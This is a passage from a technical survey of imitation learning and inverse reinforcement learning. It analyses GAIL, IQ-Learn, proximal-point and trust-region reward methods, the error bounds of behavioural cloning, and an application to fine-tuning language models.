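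Zeng and colleagues run only one round of soft policy iteration on the inner problem per cost update. Each round computes the soft Q-values of the current policy and makes the new policy proportional to $e^{-Q}$. If the cost stayed fixed, the policy would converge geometrically to the optimal one, so it can track a cost that changes slowly. For a run of $N$ iterations with cost steps proportional to $N^{-1/2}$, they prove bounds of order $N^{-1/2}$ on the distance between the policy and the optimal policy for the current cost, and on the squared gradient of the likelihood.

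Both bounds apply to averages over the whole run, so the last iteration could still be poor. A small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal likelihood only when the reward is linear in its parameters, which makes the likelihood concave. The proof assumes exact soft Q-values, but the experiments estimate them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

### The GAIL loop

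GAIL takes small steps on the policy and the cost in turn. Its name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real data. In GAIL the policy produces the samples, and the discriminator $D(s,a)$ gives the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The algorithm looks for a saddle point of

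$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big)-\lambda H(\pi),$$

which the discriminator maximises and the policy minimises. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator's weights to increase the average of $\log D$ over the learner's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the expert's.
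3. Using $\log D$ as the cost, take one step on the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), including the entropy term if $\lambda>0$.

TRPO limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the visited states, so that a noisy gradient estimate cannot change the policy too much.

Small steps are also necessary because $\log D$ is a reliable cost only near the current policy. Suppose the learner in the two-state example chooses evenly between its actions. The best discriminator then gives costs of −0.35 for staying in A, −0.81 for switching in A, −1.18 for staying in B and −0.56 for switching in B. Training fully on these costs without entropy produces a policy that always moves to B or stays there, so it visits B more often than the expert does. The best discriminator against that policy sets $D=0$ for the two actions the policy never takes. Their cost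 is then minus infinity, and the next policy would switch back to them.

Dual ascent solves for an optimal policy at each cost, whereas GAIL updates the cost toward its optimum for the current policy. If the discriminator maximizes its objective, the policy gradient under the cost $\log D$ equals the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so GAIL descends the primal objective directly.

Ho and Ermon do not prove that the loop converges. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, prove that alternating updates of this kind bring the policy to a global optimum at a sublinear rate. Their result covers general environments and four types of policy update, including TRPO, but it requires the objective to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters. GAIL's objective meets this condition if $D$ is a separate number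 for each state-action pair and the learner or the expert visits every pair. It generally does not when the parameters are the weights of a neural network, as in Ho and Ermon's experiments.

### Why the final discriminator is constant

When $\lambda=0$ and the policy's occupancy measure matches the expert's exactly, the best discriminator, $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, equals 1/2 at every state-action pair. The final cost is then $-\log2$ everywhere, and retraining a policy on this constant cost would not recover the expert.

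The matched policy stays put because its gradient is zero. It got there by following earlier discriminators, each of which showed which pairs the policy was then visiting too often or too rarely. The earlier costs need not lead a new policy to the expert either. For example, the costs computed against the evenly random policy lead to a policy that always heads for B.

In tasks that end when a robot falls over, even a constant cost of $-\log2$ per step favours longer runs, so retraining on it could teach the robot to stay upright. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that such biases can make adversarial methods score much higher, so in their own comparisons they also learn a reward for the state after termination.

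### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight $\lambda$ to zero for every task except Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Their duality result includes an entropy term, so it does not cover most of these runs. Matching the expert's occupancy measure still minimizes the objective, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

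"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. TRPO trained the experts on the true costs, and each recorded trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship learning methods with linear costs: feature expectation matching and a game-theoretic method that uses MWAL's cost class. All policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. GAIL and the two apprenticeship methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment, which was 75 million state-action pairs for Humanoid.

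| Humanoid trajectories | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| 160 | 3,655 | 5,121 | 5,412 | 10,120 |
| 240 | 5,660 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |

The Humanoid expert scored 9,575, with a standard deviation of 1,751 between runs, so GAIL's higher averages are within the expert's normal variation. The averages for Humanoid and the other large tasks cover 50 trajectories but not several training runs, so they do not measure how much the result depends on the random starting weights.

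GAIL did not win everywhere. The paper's text states that it beat all three baselines on the classic control tasks, but according to its results table, feature matching did slightly better on Mountain Car with 1, 4 and 10 trajectories and on Acrobot with 10. Behavioural cloning did much better on Reacher with little data:

| Reacher trajectories | Behavioural cloning | GAIL, $\lambda=0$ | GAIL, $\lambda=0.001$ | GAIL, $\lambda=0.01$ |
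|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −10.97 | −67.23 | −32.37 | −46.72 |
| 11 | −6.23 | −6.06 | −6.61 | −9.26 |
| 18 | −4.76 | −8.25 | −5.66 | −5.04 |

On Reacher, the expert scored −4.09 and a random policy scored −43.21. With four trajectories and no entropy term, GAIL did worse than the random policy. Setting $\lambda=0.001$ gave a statistically significant improvement with the same number of trajectories, but behavioral cloning still scored far higher. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true costs.

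### Removing the inner policy problem

The soft recursion gives the optimal policy in closed form once $Q$ is known. IQ-Learn uses this to search over Q-functions instead of costs. Any table $Q$ determines a soft value $V$ and a policy, and rearranging the recursion gives the cost for which that policy is optimal:

$$c(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

The penalised inference objective then becomes

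$$\max_Q\;\sum_sp_0(s)V(s)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c),$$

with no reinforcement learning inside it. Without the penalty $\psi$, and with exact expert occupancies, this is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, as before.

Garg and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex penalty, the saddle point is unique and the $Q$ that maximises the objective determines both the policy and the cost at that point. They don't prove how fast an algorithm approaches this maximiser. With their squared penalty $\alpha r^2$ on rewards, the objective is not concave in $Q$ when the rewards are large, although they state that it is concave. For example, in a problem with one state, two actions, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the objective curves upwards in one direction wherever both actions have the same reward above 4.

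This causes no problem for a table of Q-values, because the objective is concave in the cost and the map between costs and Q-values is smooth with a smooth inverse, so every stationary point is a global maximum. The argument does not extend to the weights of a neural network. With continuous actions, the sum over actions in $V$ becomes an integral, and the algorithm has to learn a separate policy, as in soft actor-critic.

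Recovering the cost from $Q$ requires the transition probabilities. Under the state cost in the two-state example, $Q$ is 3.008 for staying in A. Staying leads back to A, where $V=1.622$, so subtracting the discounted value gives a cost of $3.008-0.811=2.197$, or $\log9$. With the rewired controls from the earlier example, "stay" leads to B, and subtracting B's discounted value instead would give 3.295.

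Zeng and colleagues tested how well learned rewards transfer by training a simulated four-legged robot on them after disabling some of its legs. The policy trained on IQ-Learn's reward scored −1, compared with 188 for their own method's reward and 320 for the true reward. Their method's reward depends only on the state, which leaves less room for shaping and may account for part of the difference.

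### Proximal-point updates

Alternating updates can fail to settle even on a very simple problem. Take the worst value of $cx$ over all $c$ between −1 and 1, which is $|x|$, and suppose a learner wants to minimise it. If the learner starts at $x=1$, finds the worst $c$ and moves 0.3 against it, it visits 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and then alternates between 0.1 and −0.2 for ever. A proximal-point update instead minimises the whole objective plus a penalty for moving:

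$$x_{k+1}=\arg\min_x\;|x|+\frac{(x-x_k)^2}{2\times0.3}.$$

It visits 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and stays there because the worst $c$ depends on the new point, not the old one.

Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to the worst-case excess cost over a class of linear costs. They write the occupancy measure as two copies that must agree, and the multiplier on that agreement is a Q-function. Relative entropies, which are KL divergences from the previous iteration, replace the squared distance. Each iteration then has two parts. The first maximises one smooth, concave function over the cost weights and the Q-function together. The second updates the policy in closed form:

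$$\pi_k(a|s)\propto\pi_{k-1}(a|s)\,e^{-\alpha Q_k(s,a)}.$$

If every maximisation is exact, the worst-case excess cost falls as $1/N$ over $N$ iterations, apart from an error due to the finite number of demonstrations. This bound applies to a mixture of all $N$ policies, not to the last one, and it does not limit how far the recovered cost can be from the true one. If each maximisation leaves the same error $e$, the bound contains a term proportional to $\sqrt e$ that more iterations do not reduce. The theory also requires the transitions to be linear in known features and the policy at every iteration to explore those features well. It guarantees an optimisation error of $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ environment transitions.

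In small tabular environments, the method outperformed GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn, but IQ-Learn did better on CartPole and Acrobot. Viano and colleagues also used the recovered cost to train a policy in a grid where they had swapped the effects of the actions. That policy was optimal for the true cost, while the imitating policy and the original expert policy both did badly. They do not expect the recovered cost to transfer this well in general, because their method does not rule out shaping.

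### Limiting each change in the reward

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) aim for a likelihood that never falls from one reward update to the next. Their theoretical scheme, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), solves the policy problem exactly for the current reward, then approximates the likelihood at other rewards by holding that policy fixed. The approximation has the correct value and slope at the current reward, but it overestimates the likelihood elsewhere because it ignores how the policy would adapt.

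The main theorem shows that the approximation overestimates the true likelihood by at most $C\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. Subtracting $C\epsilon$ from the approximation therefore gives a lower bound on the true likelihood. A reward that maximises this bound has a likelihood at least as high as that of the current reward.

The constant $C$ is so large, however, that the rule never changes the reward. Changing rewards by at most $\epsilon$ raises the approximation by at most $\epsilon$ times the L1 distance between the two occupancy measures, and so by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The first term of $C$ alone makes the penalty at least $2|\mathcal{A}|\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is larger, so the lower bound is always highest at $\epsilon=0$. In the two-state example, where rewards are at most $\log9$ in absolute value, $C$ is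 about 380, while raising $K$ from zero improves the approximation at a rate of only 0.25. Chen and colleagues mention that the lower bound may have a maximum at the current reward and set that case aside, but it always occurs.

A penalty on the squared change would allow progress. Zeng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the likelihood changes at a bounded rate, under assumptions about the environment and the smoothness of the reward. With exact policies, this bound is enough to guarantee that sufficiently short gradient steps never lower the likelihood.

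The practical algorithm, PIRO (Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization), replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient. It raises the coefficient when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and lowers it when the reward has changed by less. It measures this change as the square root of the summed squared differences in reward over sampled pairs. It also replaces the exact policy with one trained by several rounds of soft actor-critic. The theorem does not cover these changes, so the support for PIRO comes from its experiments.

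Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with 12 other methods, including GAIL, AIRL, IQ-Learn and Zeng and colleagues' algorithm. They averaged five runs on each of five locomotion tasks and four robotics tasks, using one expert trajectory per task, except for a pen-handling task, where they used ten. PIRO had the highest score on every task except Hopper, where it scored 3,362 and GAIL scored 3,536. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm came second on the other four locomotion tasks. On Ant, for example, it scored 5,383 and PIRO scored 5,967.

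On the harder robotics tasks, PIRO scored higher than the other methods but often far below the expert. It scored 9.4 in a medium-sized maze where the expert scored 26.9, and 254 on pen handling where the expert scored 1,063. Each PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, similar to Zeng and colleagues' method but much longer than GAIL's 3 to 14 seconds.

PIRO reduces to the general single-loop method when it has no penalty and alternates one policy round with one reward step. The comparison with Zeng and colleagues' algorithm is therefore close to an ablation, but it does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra updates. In sensitivity tests, the target amount and the two factors that control the coefficient had little effect within moderate ranges.

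Baseline scores vary considerably between papers. With one expert trajectory and experts of similar quality, GAIL scored 3,016 on Humanoid in Zeng and colleagues' tests and 508 in Chen and colleagues'. Viano and colleagues reported expert-level results for their proximal-point method on four locomotion tasks, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the method scored below 1,100 on all four, while the experts scored between 3,600 and 12,300.

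### Correcting the cost after a partial policy step

Diwan and colleagues' algorithm, TRIRL, uses a partial policy step and then changes the cost so that the new policy is optimal for it. Its objective is causal entropy minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the expert's occupancy measure. In terms of costs, the algorithm starts each iteration with a cost $c_i$ and its optimal policy $\pi_i$, whose occupancy measure is $\rho_i$. It first proposes a new cost:

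$$\tilde c=(1-\epsilon)\,c_i+\epsilon\,\beta\log\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_E}.$$

Fully training a policy on $\tilde c$ would be expensive, so the algorithm limits how far the policy may move from $\pi_i$. Let $\eta$ be the multiplier on this limit. The policy step then minimises

$$-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde c]+\eta\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot|s)\big)=-(1+\eta)H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde c-\eta\log\pi_i].$$

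Because $\pi_i$ is optimal for $c_i$, $-\log\pi_i$ equals $c_i$ plus potential shaping, which does not affect the choice of policy. Dropping the shaping and dividing by $1+\eta$ shows that the new policy is exactly optimal, with no limit on its movement, for the cost

$$c_{i+1}=\frac{\tilde c+\eta\,c_i}{1+\eta}=c_i+\frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_E}-c_i\Big).$$

This is the same cost update with a shorter step. For example, if $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\eta=3$, the algorithm keeps the new policy and shortens the cost step to 0.125. The next iteration again starts from a cost and its optimal policy, so the same argument applies. The first iteration can start from zero cost and the uniformly random policy.

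The theorem applies to the latest policy and cost at every iteration, without averaging. It assumes an exact solution to the restricted policy problem and exact occupancy ratios. Diwan and colleagues also prove that the update direction has a non-negative inner product with the dual gradient, and conclude that the dual objective improves monotonically. By itself, a positive inner product guarantees improvement only for small enough steps. They acknowledge that larger values of $\epsilon$ can speed up convergence but lose the guarantee.

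The cost at convergence is also more informative than GAIL's. It equals $\beta\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, so a large $\beta$ magnifies the small mismatch that remains. With $\beta=1{,}000$, a state-action pair that the learner visits 0.1% more often than the expert has a cost of about 1.

In a gridworld experiment with exact occupancies and exact soft value iteration, TRIRL recovered the expert's policy and, apart from the usual ambiguity, the expert's reward. Over about 200 iterations, the dual objective and the KL divergence from the expert both improved steadily.

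### TRIRL in larger environments

In continuous environments, a classifier estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. The cost depends on all past classifiers, so the algorithm stores the most recent ones, usually about 100, and summarises the rest with a neural network. The version that follows the theorem most closely adds the KL penalty to the training loss with a chosen $\eta$. The best-performing version departs slightly from the theorem by enforcing the limit separately in every state and using the largest resulting multiplier.

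Diwan and colleagues tested TRIRL on eight tasks: five standard locomotion tasks, one with a four-legged robot, and two in which a humanoid robot learned to walk and run from motion-capture recordings without actions. The first six tasks had 30 demonstrations each. The baselines were GAIL, AIRL, AMP (another adversarial method), LSIQ (a successor to IQ-Learn) and NEAR, which learns a fixed reward from the expert data before training the policy. Each result covers 20 random seeds. Across all eight tasks, the best version of TRIRL had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scaled scores) of 0.788, compared with 0.330 for GAIL, the strongest baseline. The paper's reported 2.4-fold improvement comes from this comparison. The version closer to the theorem scored 0.629, or 1.9 times GAIL's score.

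The 2.4-fold figure excludes a stronger competitor, Successor Feature Matching, which matches the expert's expected feature totals without a discriminator. This method appears only in a separate comparison on the five locomotion tasks, where it averages 0.64 against 0.90 for TRIRL, though it does slightly better than TRIRL on Half-Cheetah.

The ablations suggest that the correction itself matters. Removing it while keeping the stored classifiers and the policy limit lowered performance considerably, as did adding the same policy limit to GAIL. TRIRL still outperformed GAIL with a single stored classifier on the three tasks tested. It also worked well on Ant with a nearly perfect classifier, which made GAIL fail. On the same task, TRIRL took 82 seconds per million environment steps with 100 stored classifiers, compared with 51 for GAIL.

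Diwan and colleagues then froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it from scratch, first in the original environment and then in altered ones. GAIL's constant cost would fail this test. For this test, TRIRL used a reward that was linear in learned features. Scores in the table are relative to an expert's score of 1.

| Task | TRIRL, original training | TRIRL, retrained | TRIRL, altered environment | AIRL, retrained | AIRL, altered environment |
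|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze (flipped) | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant (front legs disabled) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah (headwind) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Half-Cheetah (Mars gravity) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested | 0.12 | not tested |

NEAR, the other baseline in this test, never scored above 0.46. If the recovered reward and policy were an exact saddle point, retraining in the original environment would reproduce the original score. Retraining nearly reproduces TRIRL's score in the point maze, but on Ant the score falls from 0.91 to 0.63, so the learned reward does not fully determine the behaviour there. Success in an altered environment also depends on which of the many equivalent rewards the algorithm finds, and the linear features help narrow that choice.

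## What occupancy matching achieves with limited or unrepresentative demonstrations

Ho and Ermon's theorem takes the expert's occupancy measure as given. In practice the learner estimates it from $n$ recorded runs, by adding up the discounted visits in each run and averaging over the runs:

$$\hat\rho(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t^i=s,\ a_t^i=a\}.$$

If the runs are complete, the estimate is right on average. Cutting them off after $m$ steps omits a total occupancy of $\gamma^m/(1-\gamma)$. Ending each run with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step and counting visits without discounting also gives an estimate that is right on average.

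One run contributes at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ to any state-action pair, so the variance of its contribution is at most $\rho_E(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the standard deviations over all pairs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E\sum_{s,a}\big|\hat\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{n}}.$$

Suppose the learner picks the policy whose occupancies are closest to $\hat\rho$ in L1 distance. The expert policy is one of the candidates, so the learner's occupancies are at least as close to $\hat\rho$ as the expert's are. By the triangle inequality, their distance from the expert's occupancies is at most twice the estimation error. For costs between 0 and 1, the earlier bound on the difference in expected cost is half the L1 distance, so the learner's excess cost is at most the estimation error.

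In the two-state example with 100 recordings, the bound on the expected error is 0.4, but the real error is much smaller. The expert's discounted time in A has a standard deviation of 0.25 across runs, so its average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.025.

### Compounding errors

The usual argument for matching occupancies is that it avoids the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. Most of the theory concerns undiscounted tasks of $T$ steps, where $T$ plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The measure of performance is the performance gap, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares three quantities that a learner can match, assuming that each is matched with the same worst-case error $\varepsilon$ per step, relative to its scale.

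| What the learner matches | What it needs | Example | Largest gap, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own runs | The environment | GAIL | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Action values in the expert's states | Recordings only | Behavioural cloning | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| Action values in its own states | The environment and an expert who answers questions | DAgger | $\varepsilon\mu T$ |

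An action value is the total reward from taking an action and following a given policy afterwards. The DAgger algorithm runs the learner's policy and asks the expert what it would have done in the states reached. The recoverability constant $\mu$ is the most that a single action can change the total reward if the expert acts from then on. This constant is small when the expert can quickly undo a mistake and can be as large as $T$ otherwise.

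Swamy and colleagues use a cliff example to show that the quadratic bound is attainable. A wrong action in the first state drops the agent off the cliff, where it stays and loses 1 per step. Suppose $T=100$ and a cloned policy makes this mistake with probability 0.1 and makes no others. Its error averaged over the 100 steps of the expert's runs is 0.001, but its expected loss is about 10, which is $0.001\times100^2$. Comparing occupancies would reveal that the learner spends a tenth of its time below the cliff. For its average occupancy error to be 0.001, it could fall in only about one run in a thousand, and its expected loss would be 0.1.

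The stronger guarantee comes with a harder optimisation problem. In a tree-shaped task, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a learner that matches rewards has to search over $|\mathcal A|^T$ paths, while one that copies the expert's actions in the expert's states makes $T$ separate choices among $|\mathcal A|$ actions. Even so, *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) concluded that learning good policies requires either a simulator or an expert who answers questions.

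### The same recordings do not give the same error

The comparison above fixes $\varepsilon$, but a given set of demonstrations may allow a smaller error for one method than for another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, point out that the results with a linear dependence on $T$ assume unlimited expert data. For finite state spaces, deterministic experts and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove a bound of order $T\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n}$ on the gap for L1 matching. Earlier work bounded the gap for cloning by $T^2|\mathcal S|/n$, for policies that may differ at every time step. Matching therefore has the better guarantee until $n$ reaches about $T^2|\mathcal S|$, after which cloning does because its bound falls faster with $n$.

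Neither bound explains why GAIL often succeeds with a single trajectory. Xu and colleagues explain it for tasks in which a wrong action leads to a state with zero reward and no way out, as when a walking robot falls over. In these tasks, L1 matching has a gap of at most order $\min(1,\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n})$, regardless of $T$. If the learner reaches a state that no demonstration contains, cloning has no information about what to do there. Matching can still identify the right action, because a wrong one would prevent the learner from visiting the expert's later states. Only the last decision has no later steps to guide it, and a mistake there can lose at most 1 unit of reward.

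In other environments the bound of $T\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n}$ is tight. Xu and colleagues prove this with states that never lead to one another, so later steps give no help. A small case shows the mechanism. Each run starts in one of two states with equal probability and stays there, and the expert always takes the right action. By chance, 40% of the recordings start in the first state and 60% in the second. If the learner takes the right action in the first state with probability $p$, the L1 distance for that state at each step is

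$$|0.5p-0.4|+0.5(1-p),$$

which is 0.1 for every $p$ from 0.8 to 1. The learner may therefore act wrongly a fifth of the time in a state where every recording shows the right action, and an entropy bonus would push it that way. Cloning would copy the expert perfectly.

### When cloning does as well

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the errors of cloning need not compound. They study cloning by maximum likelihood over a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the performance gap is at most

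$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number of steps does not appear in the bound because the proof counts errors per run instead of per step. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is on a path that the expert would also have taken. A run without disagreements loses nothing and any other run loses at most $R$, so the gap is at most $R$ times the probability that a run contains a disagreement. With maximum likelihood, this probability shrinks at a rate of $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the runs are. In the cliff example, the policy that errs with probability 0.1 has a small error per step but a large one per run. It would produce the right first action in all 100 recordings with probability 0.00003, so maximum likelihood is very unlikely to choose it over the expert's policy.

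The bound is independent of $T$ only if $R$ and $\log|\Pi|$ are. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound is linear in $T$. Stationary policies on a finite state space have $\log|\Pi|=|\mathcal S|\log|\mathcal A|$. Allowing a separate policy at each step multiplies this by $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again. With 100 states, two actions, 50 steps, rewards of up to 1 per step and 10,000 recordings, the bounds, ignoring constants, are 25 for cloning with separate policies, 5 for L1 matching and 0.35 for cloning a stationary policy.

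Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on a gap of order $T/n$ for all policy classes, even when the transitions are known, the learner can query the expert and all mistakes are recoverable. For stochastic experts, the corresponding bound for cloning grows to order $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ in the worst case, and no method can do better in general. In their experiments, longer runs did not increase the gap for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but they did in a bracket-matching task. Foster and colleagues attribute that increase to the more complex network that longer sequences require.

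*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for rewards linear in known features, the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over runs approaches the best value within the reward class at a rate of $1/n$. Previous results gave $1/\sqrt n$ for a different measure of error. If the class contains a reward that explains the expert, Foster and colleagues' theorem then gives a performance gap of order $1/\sqrt n$, since entropy-regularised experts act randomly.

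Cloning and matching still differ in what they have to learn. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the number of demonstrations needed depends on the size of the policy class for cloning, but on the size of the reward class for the paper's adversarial method. Matching should therefore need fewer demonstrations when the expert's reward is simple but its policy is complex.

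### Noisy experts and limited policy classes

Foster and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this assumption impractical and instead analyses inverse reinforcement learning for learners that cannot represent the expert. Without the assumption, cloning's errors can compound again. Foster and colleagues show that if the best policy in the class disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, cloning by classification can have a gap of order $\varepsilon RT$. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) argues that efficient offline algorithms are unlikely to improve substantially on such a dependence on length in the worst case. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports a separate problem with continuous actions,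 where cloning a deterministic expert by maximum likelihood can fail even with deterministic transitions.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action at each step is replaced, with probability $\eta$, by one drawn from a noise distribution. The learner sees the noisy runs but wants to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. Even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly, learning from recordings alone can require a number of runs proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=100$, this factor is about 46,000. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only as $T^2$. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, this interactive training clearly outperformed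 cloning when the teacher was noisy.

Matching occupancies doesn't remove the noise, since a perfect match would reproduce the expert's slips as often as its sound actions.

### Correct actions in the wrong proportions

Demonstrations can also misrepresent how often the expert visits each state. A teacher may concentrate on the hardest situations, or give isolated examples instead of complete runs. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-state example in which a correct action for every state is not enough for LPAL or GAIL. Its formula for the expert's occupancies violates the flow constraints, but solving those constraints with specific numbers confirms the effect.

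A run starts in state X with probability 8/9 and otherwise in state Y, and the discount factor is 0.5. In X the agent can hold, which keeps it there with probability 8/9, or leave, which takes it to Y. It can never return from Y, where it has only one action. The expert always holds, so its occupancies are 1.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. The dataset contains one correct action for each state, so the estimate divides the total occupancy of 2 equally between them.

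| | Hold in X | Leave X | Y | Probability of leaving when in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the demonstrations | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Expert, and cloning | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LPAL | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| GAIL without entropy | 1.48 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

LPAL, as Doko and colleagues define it, minimises the largest difference from the estimate at any state-action pair. The original version, which uses non-negative weights, leaves X even more often, with probability 3/8. The estimate violates the flow constraints, so both methods choose the nearest occupancy measure that some policy can produce. Leaving X brings the time spent in Y closer to the estimate, but no demonstration contains that action. Cloning copies the demonstrated action regardless of how often each state appears.

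LPAL fails to recover the expert's policy only if the expert spends more than half of its discounted time in X, and GAIL fails only if that share is even larger. If both probabilities were 4/5 instead of 8/9, the expert would spend two-thirds of its time in X. LPAL's policy would then leave with probability 1/6, but GAIL would return the expert's policy.

Doko and colleagues' method, ROIL, uses the demonstrated actions but not how often each state appears in the demonstrations. Among the policies that agree with the demonstrations, it picks the one whose return falls least short of any other's in the worst case over a given class of rewards. A linear program finds this policy. If the expert is deterministic and the demonstrations cover every state, only the expert's policy agrees with them, so ROIL recovers it.

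The experiments used a 40-by-40 grid whose coloured squares determined the reward, with up to 10,000 demonstrated state-action pairs and ten random seeds. LPAL performed very well when the states came from the expert's own runs. LPAL and GAIL did badly when a random policy chose the states and the expert supplied only the actions, and more data did not reliably help. ROIL worked well in both cases, although it was overly conservative with small datasets. A variant that discards rewards under which the demonstrations look poor reduced this problem.

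Ignoring the proportions can also discard useful information, as Doko and colleagues show with a counterexample to ROIL. From the start state, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives −1. The expert chooses the first, but the dataset contains only actions from the good state. With no evidence about the initial choice, ROIL picks each action with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0, while the expert's is 1 with a discount factor of 0.5. LPAL would choose the first action because the data come from the state it leads to. Doko and colleagues therefore also propose a version of ROIL that considers only policies whose feature totals are close to those in the data. It has essentially the same error bound as LPAL, and the bound is useful only if the estimated totals are accurate.

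### Language models

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Every action lengthens the text, so no state can occur twice in a run, and each state records everything that led to it. For a prompt $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the occupancy of a text and its next token is therefore

$$\rho_\pi\big((x,y_1\dots y_{t-1}),\,y_t\big)=\gamma^{t-1}\,p(x)\,\Pr_\pi\big(\text{the response begins } y_1\dots y_t\mid x\big).$$

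If two models have the same occupancies, they give every possible beginning of a response the same probability. With a token that marks the end, this includes every complete response, so matching token-level occupancies is the same as matching the distribution of whole responses. This rules out the situation in the two-state example, where a mixture of policies could have the expert's occupancies but a different distribution of runs.

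The transitions are also deterministic, since adding a token has only one result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that in this case entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood over the corresponding policies have the same solutions on any finite dataset. Matching with unrestricted rewards would therefore add nothing to supervised fine-tuning, the standard form of cloning for language models. If each prompt had only one demonstration, a policy that matched the data exactly would reproduce the demonstrations word for word.

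*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead matches a few features of whole responses. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The discriminator can do no better than chance exactly when the demonstrations and the model's responses have the same average for every one of these quantities. The model then trains on the discriminator's score, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

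Wiliński and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on responses GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. Despite the paper's title, no humans wrote the demonstrations. Another model compared the trained model's responses with the original model's, and the table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
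|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
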